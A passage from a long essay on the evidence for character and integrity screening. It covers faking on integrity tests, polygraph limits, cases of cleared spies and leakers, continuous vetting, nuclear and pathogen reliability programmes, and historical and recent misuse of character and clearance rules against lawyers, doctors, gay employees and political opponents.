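If single tests correlate at .23, as the children's did, the average of ten tests would correlate at .75 with the average of another ten. A child who cheats more than most across ten tests will very probably do so across the next ten.

Experiments with adults support this. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies in which people could cheat, to measure more precisely the link that earlier work had found between high Honesty-Humility and less cheating. Cohen and colleagues also presented their results as evidence against situationism, because traits predicted misconduct more consistently than income or the enforcement of an ethics code. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since a few survey questions about an employer capture little of a workplace's influence.

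People seem to have lasting differences in honesty, but these are less useful for security than they might appear. By the same arithmetic, even a perfect measure of a child's average honesty would correlate only .48 with the child's behavior on a single occasion. Tests of character should therefore work best for misconduct that people have the chance to commit every week, such as padding expenses. But betraying a secret may take one decision, under pressures the person has never faced. Markowitz and Levine (2021), in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, argue that the effects of personality and situation may not simply add up. If so, someone's ordinary conduct may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a foreign agent's offer.

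### Faking and coaching

One question in the study by Cohen and colleagues asks people to imagine a shop assistant has given them too much change, and to rate how uncomfortable they would feel about keeping it. The participants answered anonymously and had nothing to gain by lying. But an applicant who wants the job can easily work out the right answer. Cohen and colleagues say researchers still need to test the questionnaires on people who can be identified and want to make a good impression.

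Ordinary faking does not seem to ruin integrity tests. In the 2012 analysis, the raw correlation with job performance was .11 in studies that followed real applicants and .12 across all the studies. Perhaps most applicants exaggerate by a similar amount, which leaves their ranking much the same. But an average across thousands of people applying for shop work cannot show how well the test would work on someone who has prepared for it. Ones and colleagues suspected that applicants for more complex jobs would be better at faking, and these jobs are the most likely to involve secrets.

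The polygraph has the same weakness. People can deliberately change all the responses it measures by physical or mental effort, such as silently counting backwards, according to IT World Canada. According to the National Research Council, some countermeasures let liars pass in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether they would fool an examiner trained to spot them. The reviewers had no access to any classified research on the question. They worried most about serious threats such as foreign spies, who have the motive and resources to practise countermeasures.

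Coaching helps the people a test is meant to find pass it, but doesn't reduce the number of innocent people who fail. If training halved a spy's chance of failing the polygraph in the low-threshold example, the test would catch four spies instead of eight, and 1,598 loyal employees would still fail. Accuracy figures from studies of untrained volunteers are therefore likely to be too high for trained spies, the people it matters most to catch.

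Answers that an employer can check against records are harder to fake. Levin cites research on police recruits who described their past, including crime and drug use, before they were hired. Those who left things out or contradicted themselves were more likely to face discipline later. This finding lends some support to the weight that bar committees and clearance officials give to candour, although checking for omissions would not catch a spy with a clean record, who has nothing to leave out.

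## Cleared insiders and the programmes meant to catch them

Most Americans known to have spied against their country passed a character check first. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related crimes, about two-thirds of whom held a security clearance when they began. Security officials call such people insiders because they do harm with access they were given. The best-known cases show what the checks missed and what managers and colleagues overlooked afterwards.

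### Four people who passed

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. The agency knew that he drank heavily and that in 1976 he had left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. It still made him head of a counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in 1983, which gave him the names of its Soviet agents. By 1985 he was in debt and going through an expensive divorce. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed.

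Ames then bought a house for $540,000 in cash and drove a Jaguar to work. Many colleagues saw the drinking and the spending, but few said anything. One reported his new wealth in 1989, but the inquiry moved slowly, and Ames's cover story was that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. He died in January 2026, aged 84, while serving a life sentence.

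Edward Snowden had a cleaner record. The CIA hired him in 2006, and he later worked for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. A company that did background checks for the government reinvestigated him in 2011. According to press reports, a later official review found that the company had not verified his account of a security violation at the CIA and had learned little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend. A better investigation might have raised questions about his time at the CIA, but nobody has since reported any arrests or heavy debts.

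In 2012 Snowden began copying classified files in bulk, and in June 2013 newspapers started to publish them. He says he acted because he thought the NSA's mass surveillance was wrong. A 2016 House Intelligence Committee report, which Snowden and his supporters rejected, claimed that the copying began soon after a row with his managers. The NSA told Congress that an employee had let him use their credentials without knowing what he planned. US prosecutors charged him, but he fled to Russia, which made him a citizen in 2022. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which he had exposed, was illegal. Many people regard him as a whistleblower, and a check on debts and arrests cannot identify someone who will break the rules on principle.

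Jack Teixeira's school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about guns and petrol bombs, and the local police twice refused him a firearms permit because of it. He still joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 as a computer technician in an intelligence unit. By 2022 he was sharing classified reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects with friends on Discord, a chat service.

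Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence reports in September 2022 and told him to stop. They later found him reading reports that had nothing to do with his job. An Air Force inquiry concluded that some members of his unit knew enough to alert security officials but deliberately did not, partly because they feared an overreaction. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force disciplined 15 other people.

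Bruce Ivins is the hardest of the four to interpret because he never stood trial. He was a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980, mostly on anthrax vaccines. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI came to believe it was Ivins. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone. Some former colleagues doubted that conclusion, and a scientific review in 2011 found that the genetic evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from.

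Even if Ivins was innocent, his clearance looks like a mistake. In 2000 he described paranoid thoughts in emails to a former colleague. An independent panel led by a psychiatrist later studied his medical records and found a long history of mental illness and secret acts of revenge, including break-ins at sorority houses. The panel thought this history should have disqualified him and that the Army could have found it in his records if it had looked.

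A more careful check at entry would probably have kept Ivins out of the laboratory, and might have stopped Teixeira. It would have done little about Ames, whose debts and divorce came two decades after he joined, and perhaps not much about Snowden. People around Ames, Teixeira and Ivins saw signs of trouble but mostly kept quiet. That reluctance is common. In a 1994 national survey that Herbig cites, Americans split evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation at once and those who would first try to talk the person out of it. In later focus groups, people said they would report something serious if it was clearly connected with security, but they were less sure about a colleague's drinking or divorce.

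### Motive, timing and life crises

Herbig's study is the fourth in a series from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The US Defense Department set up the centre in 1986, after the FBI discovered that the Navy radio specialist John Walker had been selling codes to the Soviet Union since the 1960s. The table shows the main motives of the spies in Herbig's study, grouped by when they began spying.

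| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Other | 16% | 12% | 12% |

"Divided loyalties" means a commitment to another country or cause, and "other" is mostly a wish to please someone. Since 1990, money and divided loyalties have been almost equally common motives, and 68% of the spies in that group were never paid. A credit check will reveal little about someone who spies for free. The motives are also uncertain, because researchers inferred them mainly from press reports and court papers. Herbig warns that spies tend to describe their motives favourably after they are caught.

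The age at which people began spying gives a rough idea of how long they had been working beforehand. Of those who began after 1990, 51% were 40 or older and only 16% were under 30. Of those who began in the 1980s, 56% were under 30, many of them servicemen who tried to sell secrets and failed. Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (2002) concluded that very few people apply for access intending to spy. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study of 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material, makes the same point about insiders in general. Ames and Ivins had each worked for about twenty years before the crimes attributed to them, and Snowden for about six, but Teixeira started leaking within about a year of getting his clearance.

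Many spies were in personal trouble when they started spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of 150 spies had gone through a crisis in the preceding months, such as a divorce, a death or a failed love affair. In Herbig's larger group, a third were reported to have trouble with debt, and about one in ten had marital problems. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a problem builds over months until a smaller event, such as another lawyer's bill during a divorce, sets off the crime.

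Herbig and Wiskoff also found that 80% of spies had shown at least one behaviour that clearance officials treat as a concern. About 27% used illegal drugs, the same share drank too much, and 39% had debts that made them willing to sell secrets. Some had criminal records before they were cleared. Walker had been convicted of burglary as a teenager, and Roderick Ramsay, who helped sell NATO's defence plans to the Soviet bloc, had robbed a bank in Vermont the year he joined the Army.

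Jaros and colleagues found at least one warning sign in a similar proportion of offenders, 78%, but used a method that psychologists developed for assessing threats of violence. It covers factors such as planning, worrying remarks and major life events. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone who was not an accomplice what they were doing, and in 32 of the 83 cases other people had noticed something wrong before the arrest.

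The same researchers compared the offenders' behaviour with the official clearance guidelines and found the closest matches in foreign ties, personal conduct and the mishandling of protected information. Problems with money, alcohol, drugs and sex were among the least common matches, yet the system denies clearances mainly over finances. But the comparison favours some guidelines over others. Anyone who smuggles out documents has mishandled protected information almost by definition, so that match doesn't help predict the crime.

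### What case histories cannot show

Herbig and Wiskoff warn that their 80% figure cannot predict espionage, because nobody knows how many loyal employees behave in the same ways. Suppose 5% of the 4.2 million cleared people, or 210,000, go through a crisis such as a divorce or bereavement in a given year. In the 1990s about two known spies started each year, and a quarter of spies had a recent crisis, so flagging everyone in a crisis would catch about one spy every two years. People in a crisis would still be about five times as likely to spy as the average employee. But if 25% of loyal staff had a crisis each year, the warning sign would be worthless, even though the spies' case histories would look the same.

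The studies also include only spies who were caught and publicly named. According to *Be Aware*, an article on Military.com, the main ways of catching spies are sources inside foreign intelligence services, routine counterintelligence monitoring, tips from friends or spouses, and the spies' own mistakes. Careful spies who tell nobody and work for a service the United States has not penetrated are therefore likely to be missing from the data. Government policy also affects how many cases become public. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a new willingness to prosecute.

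This affects one of Herbig's more hopeful findings. Of the spies who started between 1947 and 1979, 37% lasted at least five years, compared with 18% of those who started after 1990. She takes this as good news for counterintelligence, and it may be, but the study doesn't include anyone who began spying in 2005 and hasn't been caught. The FBI arrested Robert Lipka, a former NSA employee, in 1996, thirty years after he left the agency. The share of recent spies with long careers may rise as the FBI finds more of them.

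Hindsight also skews the comparison, because reporters and investigators look for odd behaviour after an arrest and nobody searches the lives of loyal clerks as thoroughly. On the other hand, some warning signs are probably undercounted, because obscure cases got little press coverage and Herbig and Wiskoff counted a problem as absent when no source mentioned it. There is no way to tell how far these errors cancel out.

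A better study would start with a large group of cleared employees, record their debts, divorces and reprimands as they happened, and count who later broke the rules. Espionage is too rare for this to work well, but lesser security violations are common enough. The Defense Department already holds most of the data such a study would need.

### Continuous vetting

Case histories are a strong argument against relying on a single check at entry. Until recently, the government rescreened people with a Top Secret clearance about every five years and those with a Secret clearance about every ten. That left long gaps, and the reviews were weak. Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six spies who were rescreened and kept their clearances while they were spying.

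Continuous vetting has replaced these reviews. DCSA, the agency that makes most clearance decisions, compares the names of cleared people with criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, and receives an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. Staff first confirm that the alert concerns the right person and matters for security. They can then ask for an explanation, refer the case to an adjudicator or have the person's access suspended. The system covers nearly all cleared people, about 4.18 million in 2025. DCSA is also bringing in AI, and in June 2026 an official told Defense One that the agency was trying to have it make very small decisions and pass the results to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

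The system must find some problems sooner, since a computer that checks arrest records continuously will detect an arrest before an investigator who looks every five years. It is much less clear whether it catches more insiders. The agency's headline figures describe how many people it covers and how fast it works. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many alerts it produces, how many turn out to matter, and how many people with alerts had betrayed secrets. Reliable public figures on those questions are scarce, and the audit office found that most of the clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes personnel security in general as an immature discipline in which many practices rest on limited evidence.

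The four cases give a rough test of continuous vetting. It might have caught Ames, who had debts and then a lot of unexplained money, but only if these had left traces in a database that somebody checked. It would probably have missed Snowden, who had no such record, and Ivins, whose troubles were mostly in his medical files. Teixeira's case is the most informative, because the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce by the end of 2021 and he leaked secrets for more than a year after that. He had not been arrested or gone bankrupt, so the system had nothing to find, but his supervisors and online friends could see what he was doing.

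Employers can also watch what people do with the information itself, and software now tracks how staff move files on government computers. But Jaros and colleagues found that the most common way to steal material was to carry it out of the building, usually in something ordinary like a bag, which this software doesn't detect. Brian Regan, whom the FBI arrested in 2001, took out more than 20,000 pages in his gym bag. A commission had recommended in 1985 that the Defense Department search bags at its entrances, but the department never did, presumably because it was impractical. Jaros and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, with fewer places to print sensitive files and random searches. These measures also work on people who show no warning signs.

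### Reliability programmes for nuclear work

The armed forces go further with people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, a commander must certify each person as fit after reviewing their service and medical records, and can withdraw the certificate at any time. Supervisors and colleagues must report changes in behaviour, and members of the program must report their own problems, including new medication. The Energy Department runs a similar scheme for staff who handle nuclear materials, with yearly recertification and random drug and alcohol tests.

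These programmes remove people far more often than clearance officials do. In the late 1970s the military nuclear programme covered more than 100,000 people and removed roughly 5,000 of them a year, or between 4% and 5%, often because of drugs or alcohol. In 2021, 0.22% of Defense Department clearance cases ended in denial or revocation. The military programme's removal rate is probably lower now, because drug use in the forces has fallen since the 1970s.

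The military was mostly looking for people who might be drunk, ill or careless around a warhead, so a 4% removal rate doesn't mean that 4% of these people were dangerous. Such problems are common enough for a supervisor to see. Acting on weak evidence is also easier to justify here than with a clearance or a licence, because a missile technician with a drinking problem can usually move to other duties and may later return.

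Nobody has ever used an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the reliability programme is not the only reason. The two-person rule requires two authorised people for any sensitive task, and many weapons have coded locks. Both safeguards would protect the weapons even if the programme had approved the wrong person. Researchers can't separate the programme's effect from that of the other safeguards, because every unit that handles nuclear weapons uses all of these precautions.

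### Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens

Scientists who study anthrax or Ebola are a closer precedent for AI researchers than missile crews are. Most work in universities and hospitals, their research is usually unclassified, many are foreign, and they can easily switch to another subject. Since 2002, American laboratories have had to register if they hold any of the germs and toxins that the government calls select agents. Everyone who needs access must pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checks fingerprints and federal databases. The law excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and citizens of countries that sponsor terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

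After the government named Ivins as the anthrax suspect, it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether these scientists needed a full reliability programme like the nuclear one. Such a programme could have included psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks and reviews of medical records. The board looked at seven existing schemes and held a public consultation. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (NSABB, 2009), advised against a national programme.

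The board's main reason was the lack of evidence. It listed the qualities a trustworthy scientist should have, such as being emotionally stable, having a good attitude to safety rules and not being vulnerable to coercion. It found that some of these were very hard to measure, and that nobody had shown that people who lacked them were more likely to become insider threats. Psychological tests can detect severe mental illness, but the board thought spotting malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It considered credit checks close to meaningless for a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to tenured professors. It also found no objective rule for using any of this information to make a decision about a person.

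The second reason was the harm to science. The board expected burdensome checks to push talented young researchers into other fields and move some of the work abroad, which could leave the country less prepared for an epidemic. It also suggested that strict rules might increase the insider threat by isolating these scientists from their colleagues. The board knew the field, but it was predicting these effects rather than measuring them.

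The board was less demanding of evidence that supported its conclusions. Fewer than 1% of applicants had failed the federal check, and the board took this as a sign that institutions were already weeding out unsuitable people. The low rate could equally mean that hardly any applicants were unsuitable, or that searching criminal databases does not find those who are. The board recommended engaged leaders and close teamwork as the best defence, mainly because the people it consulted repeatedly said so. It also judged from history that the insider threat was small, although officials had not briefed it on how the Army had assessed the reliability of the main suspect in the most important case.

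Ivins's medical history, now public, slightly weakens the board's conclusion, because a reliability programme that properly reviewed medical records might well have excluded him. The same review would also have excluded scientists with a psychiatric history who would never have hurt anyone, so his case doesn't refute the argument about prediction. The board's case against relying on these tests to find malicious people still looks largely right, but its case against reviewing records more carefully looks weaker.

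The board did ask the government to make permanent the FBI's new practice of rechecking approved scientists against databases about every six months, an early form of continuous vetting. It told institutions to phone former employers instead of relying on reference letters, and to make it easier for junior staff to report a senior scientist. It also wanted the list of select agents shortened or divided by risk, so that the strictest rules would not apply to all of them. Another 2009 report, the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, noted that people in several major espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening, so it also considered how to monitor staff after they were hired.

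The slides from NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* record a general lack of support among scientists for the two-person rule. The board's later guidance, summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility*, did not recommend the rule or video monitoring for broad use, and left each institution to weigh the risks and effects. The rule also protects germs less well than warheads, which can be counted. A scientist can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, so a laboratory may never notice that anything is missing. Model weights have the same weakness, because copying them leaves the original in place.

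The government then went further than the board had advised, but only for the most dangerous agents. President Obama ordered a review in 2010, and new rules in 2012 created a top category called Tier 1, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Institutions that hold Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report their own and their colleagues' problems, and must train staff to recognise insider threats. For all select agents, the rules shortened the federal approval from five years to three.

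The 2012 rules largely let each institution decide how to assess its scientists, so one university may interview a scientist's previous supervisors while another also orders a psychological evaluation. This avoids the single national programme that the board opposed, but it makes it hard to learn whether any of the methods work, since institutions use different tests and have almost no known insiders to check them against.

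## How character requirements have been used to exclude and punish

A character test can exclude people even if it predicts very little. Bar committees, medical authorities and governments have used character rules against people whose origins, politics or private lives they disliked. Court records and historians' work describe these cases in detail, but somebody contested most of them, so they are a poor guide to how officials treated ordinary applicants.

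### Immigrants and other outsiders at the bar

American states expected lawyers to have good character from early on, and Massachusetts once asked applicants for a reference from their minister. But states rarely enforced the rule. Swisher (2008), in *The Troubling Rise of the Legal Profession's Good Moral Character*, found almost no reported refusals on character grounds in the nineteenth century.

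Women were the main exception. Illinois refused Myra Bradwell a law licence because a married woman could not make binding contracts, and the US Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1873. One justice added that women's "natural and proper timidity" made them unfit for many occupations. The Practice counts this as an exclusion on character grounds. Illinois based its refusal on marriage law, but the justice treated a prejudice about a group as a fact about an applicant, as some character committees later did.

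The bar began to screen applicants' character seriously in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when the sons of Eastern European immigrants, many of them Jewish, were becoming lawyers. By 1928 nearly every state had a character requirement. Levin cites the sociologist Richard Abel, who argued that established lawyers used citizenship rules and character tests to keep the profession homogeneous and protect its status. At an early bar examiners' conference, a former chairman of the American Bar Association's section on legal education said that applicants sometimes had wonderful character evidence even though their parents were born in Russia. Character rules also spread to barbers, boxers and piano tuners in the same period, as licensing grew generally, so prejudice was not the only cause.

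Pennsylvania went furthest in screening applicants' character. From 1928, a county board of lawyers interviewed students about their character before they started law school and again before admission to the bar. Each student also needed a practising lawyer as a sponsor and had to complete a six-month clerkship. The historian Jerold Auerbach concluded in *Unequal Justice* (1976) that fewer Jewish applicants got through afterwards. In Philadelphia, no Black applicant joined the bar between 1933 and 1943. The boards could exclude people without openly refusing many of them, because a student whom no lawyer would sponsor never reached the final interview. Nobody can separate the effect of the interviews from that of the sponsorship rule or the Depression, which left few families able to pay for law school.

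### Pacifists and Communists

Clyde Summers, later a leading professor of labour law, passed the Illinois bar exam during the Second World War, but the state's character committee would not approve him because he had a religious objection to all use of force. Illinois's constitution made men liable to serve in the state militia in wartime, and lawyers had to swear to support that constitution. In *In re Summers* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the state could refuse him because he could not take the oath in good faith. Justice Hugo Black pointed out in dissent that Illinois had not drafted anyone into its militia since 1864.

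During the Cold War, bar committees used character requirements to exclude Communists. New Mexico would not let Rudolph Schware sit the bar exam because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1932 to 1940, had used false names in the 1930s, and had several arrests but no convictions. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled for him without dissent. It held that none of this evidence, most of it more than fifteen years old, could reasonably support a finding of bad character in the 1950s. *Schware* established that a requirement for admission must have a rational connection with fitness to practise.

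On the same day, the court decided the first of two cases about Raphael Konigsberg, whom California had refused admission to the bar after he declined to answer questions about Communist Party membership. The court held that the evidence did not justify doubts about his character or loyalty. It also warned that "good moral character" was a vague standard that officials could easily adapt to their own prejudices.

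California's committee then held new hearings and asked Konigsberg the same questions. He again refused to answer, and the committee rejected him for obstructing its investigation. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld that decision five to four. California admitted him in 1978.

The court's decision against George Anastaplo, made on the same day in 1961 and by the same margin, is harder to defend. Anastaplo was a war veteran with an excellent academic record, and the Illinois committee had no evidence that he had ever been a Communist. Its members became suspicious when he wrote that people had a right to overthrow an oppressive government, a view he took from the Declaration of Independence. They asked whether he belonged to the Communist Party, and he refused on principle to answer. The court held that Illinois could exclude him for the refusal alone. He never practised law and taught for the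 rest of his career.

After *Schware*, a committee could not easily exclude someone for past party membership, but after *Konigsberg* and *Anastaplo* it could ask about membership and exclude anyone who would not reply. Because not replying was a procedural ground, the committee did not have to show any connection between the applicant's politics and legal work. Lack of candour, still one of the most common reasons for refusing applicants, can be used in the same way. In 1971 the Supreme Court stopped Arizona and Ohio from asking very broad questions about political associations, but it let New York ask narrower ones. In 2018, according to The Practice, New York's form still asked whether applicants had helped to organise a group that they knew advocated the violent overthrow of the government.

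### Sex and debt

By the 1970s, committees were asking more about applicants' private lives. UMKC School of Law's *Good Moral Character*, a set of teaching materials, reprints the Florida Supreme Court's decision in *In re Eimers* (1978). The applicant had passed the Florida bar exam and had already qualified for the Pennsylvania bar. After he told Florida's examiners at a hearing that he was gay, they asked the court whether a gay applicant could have good moral character.

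The Florida Supreme Court ruled that a man's homosexual orientation did not disqualify him from becoming a lawyer. It reasoned that character rules exist to stop lawyers from cheating clients or corrupting the courts, and that a preference for men made neither more likely. But the ruling covered only orientation and left open what would happen if an applicant had acted on it. One judge dissented because he wanted the board to find out whether the applicant had committed homosexual acts, which were then a crime in Florida. In a later case, the court told the board that private sex between consenting adults was not relevant to an applicant's fitness to practice law.

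A Virginia judge refused Bonnie Cord a certificate of good character because she lived with a man she had not married. Virginia's Supreme Court overruled the judge in 1979, finding no rational connection between her living arrangements and her fitness to practise law. Both courts relied on the test from *Schware*.

Deborah Rhode surveyed bar examiners across the country for her 1985 article *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, and found that many still asked about cohabitation and consensual sex. Decisions were also inconsistent. One local committee in Michigan declined to approve an applicant who had broken fishing-licence rules ten years earlier, while at about the same time the state's central board admitted people convicted of child molesting and of conspiring to bomb a public building. Most examiners told her that employers' comments on applicants were rarely or virtually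 never useful. According to Levin's summary, 41% of jurisdictions had refused nobody on character grounds, and the overall refusal rate was about 0.2%. The screening directly excluded almost no one, but committees could still make applicants discuss their sex lives.

Debt is a more defensible subject, because lawyers handle clients' money and overdue accounts were among the few items that predicted later discipline in Connecticut. But committees had to decide which debts were blameworthy. In 1979 Minnesota's Supreme Court refused to admit an applicant, Gahan, who had defaulted on $14,000 of student loans. Federal law barred the court from penalising him for going bankrupt, so it relied on his failure to pay beforehand, when he was single, healthy and earning up to $18,000 a year. In 1978 Florida's Supreme Court admitted one bankrupt applicant and refused another after judging how each had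 behaved. Such judgements may have been right, but applicants could not have predicted them.

### Doctors

Most of the well-documented cases in medicine involve doctors who were already licensed. In 1887 Britain's General Medical Council struck off Henry Allbutt, a Leeds doctor, for "infamous conduct" after he published *The Wife's Handbook*, which explained contraception. The council objected that he had sold it "at so low a price" that young people could buy it. In 1911 it struck off Frederick Axham for giving anaesthetics to the patients of Herbert Barker, a popular bonesetter with no medical degree. Axham had broken a clear rule against helping unqualified practitioners, which had a safety purpose. The king knighted Barker in 1922, but the council never restored Axham, who died in 1926.

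Cold War politics also affected the licensing of American doctors. Edward Barsky, a New York surgeon, ran a committee that helped refugees from Franco's Spain. He refused to hand its records to the House Un-American Activities Committee and went to prison for contempt of Congress. New York's Board of Regents, which oversaw medical licences, then suspended him from practice for six months, against the advice of its own discipline committee. In *Barsky v. Board of Regents* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension by six votes to three, because state law allowed discipline for any crime. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that when a doctor could not save lives in America because he opposed Franco, it was time to "call a halt".

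Recent disputes are less clear-cut. In 2022 California made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give Covid patients advice that contradicted "contemporary scientific consensus". The law aimed to protect patients from bad advice, which is a normal job for a medical board. A federal judge found the phrase too vague and blocked the law for the doctors who had sued, and the state repealed it in 2023. Also in 2023, Indiana's medical board reprimanded the doctor Caitlin Bernard and fined her $3,000 for breaching privacy rules, after she told a reporter about a ten-year-old rape victim who had come from Ohio for an abortion. The state's attorney general, an opponent of abortion, had brought the complaint, and Indiana's Supreme Court later reprimanded him for comments he had made about her.

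In 2024, a British tribunal suspended Sarah Benn, a family doctor, for five months because she had repeatedly broken a court order against protests at an oil terminal. Nobody had questioned her treatment of patients. The tribunal reasoned that a doctor who defies the courts damages public confidence in the profession. Bernard and Benn both broke rules that applied to everyone, so neither case is as clear an abuse as Allbutt's. But a duty to protect public confidence makes it easier to punish doctors for conduct the public dislikes, whether or not it puts patients at risk.

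### Gay employees and Robert Oppenheimer

In April 1953 President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10450, which extended the government's existing loyalty checks to character. Agencies had to consider any "immoral, or notoriously disgraceful conduct", drunkenness, drug addiction and "sexual perversion", and could keep an employee only if doing so was clearly consistent with national security. The order covered the whole civil service, including people who never handled secret information. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court limited summary dismissals under the order to sensitive posts.

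The government had already been forcing out gay employees, and the order made this standard policy. In *The Lavender Scare* (2004), the historian David Johnson estimated that about 5,000 people lost federal jobs for this reason during the early Cold War. Nobody has an exact count, because many resigned quietly when investigators confronted them.

Officials justified the dismissals by arguing that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees, but they had almost no evidence. When a Senate committee investigated in 1950, its one example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence chief who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Decades later, Theodore Sarbin reported for PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre, that only six of 117 known American spies since 1945 were known to be gay, and that none of them had spied because of blackmail. The policy also created much of the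 blackmail risk it was meant to prevent, because employees who would lose their jobs if exposed had a strong reason to give in to blackmail.

The Army Map Service dismissed Frank Kameny, an astronomer, in 1957 because he was gay, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 1961. The Civil Service Commission dropped its ban on gay employees in 1975, but clearance officials continued to treat homosexuality as a concern until President Clinton ordered in 1995 that nobody should lose a clearance solely because of sexual orientation.

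The most famous clearance case is that of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear work, suspended his clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was his personal enemy. Many of the charges concerned his ties to Communist friends and relatives, which the commission already knew about when it cleared him in 1947. Another charge was that he had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb.

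The Atomic Energy Commission chose a three-man board, which heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could read his FBI file, but Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see the classified parts of it. The FBI had tapped his phones and passed on what he told his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, citing "fundamental defects in his character", a day before his consulting contract was due to end.

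The commission did have some evidence against Oppenheimer. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had sounded him out on passing information to the Soviet Union, and modern clearance officials would treat such a lie as serious. But the commission had known about the lie for years, and found it disqualifying only after he had made powerful enemies. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's role, annulled the decision, saying that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly.

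### Clearances withdrawn since 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. He also revoked the clearance of John Bolton, his former national security adviser and a critic. In March he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 named people. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), they included Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, Antony Blinken and Joe Biden, and the order extended to the rest of Biden's family. Trump said their access was no longer in the national interest.

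Another name on the March list was Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and people fighting to keep their clearances. Trump also issued orders against law firms whose past clients or staff he objected to. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group that opposed the orders, describes how lawyers at Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey were to lose their clearances and be shut out of federal buildings, contracts and jobs. A fifth firm, Paul Weiss, promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight other firms made similar deals without waiting for an order.

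In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Christopher Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and had publicly rejected claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a private security company, and Krebs resigned from the company within days. In August Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials. A year later, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026), the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, who had run the Air Force under Biden. The administration said he had disclosed sensitive information about a jet that Qatar had given Trump. Kendall denies disclosing classified information. If he did disclose any, the revocation could be an ordinary one, but outsiders can't tell. Kendall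 said he would sue and hired Zaid as his lawyer.

The people who went to court have mostly won so far. Four district judges struck down the orders against the four law firms. In December 2025 another district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance (Correct)* (2025) quotes him calling the revocation "retribution". Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance* reports that he found Zaid likely to show that the government had punished him for his speech and denied him a fair procedure. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which protects Zaid while the case continues, and it does not cover the other people on the list.

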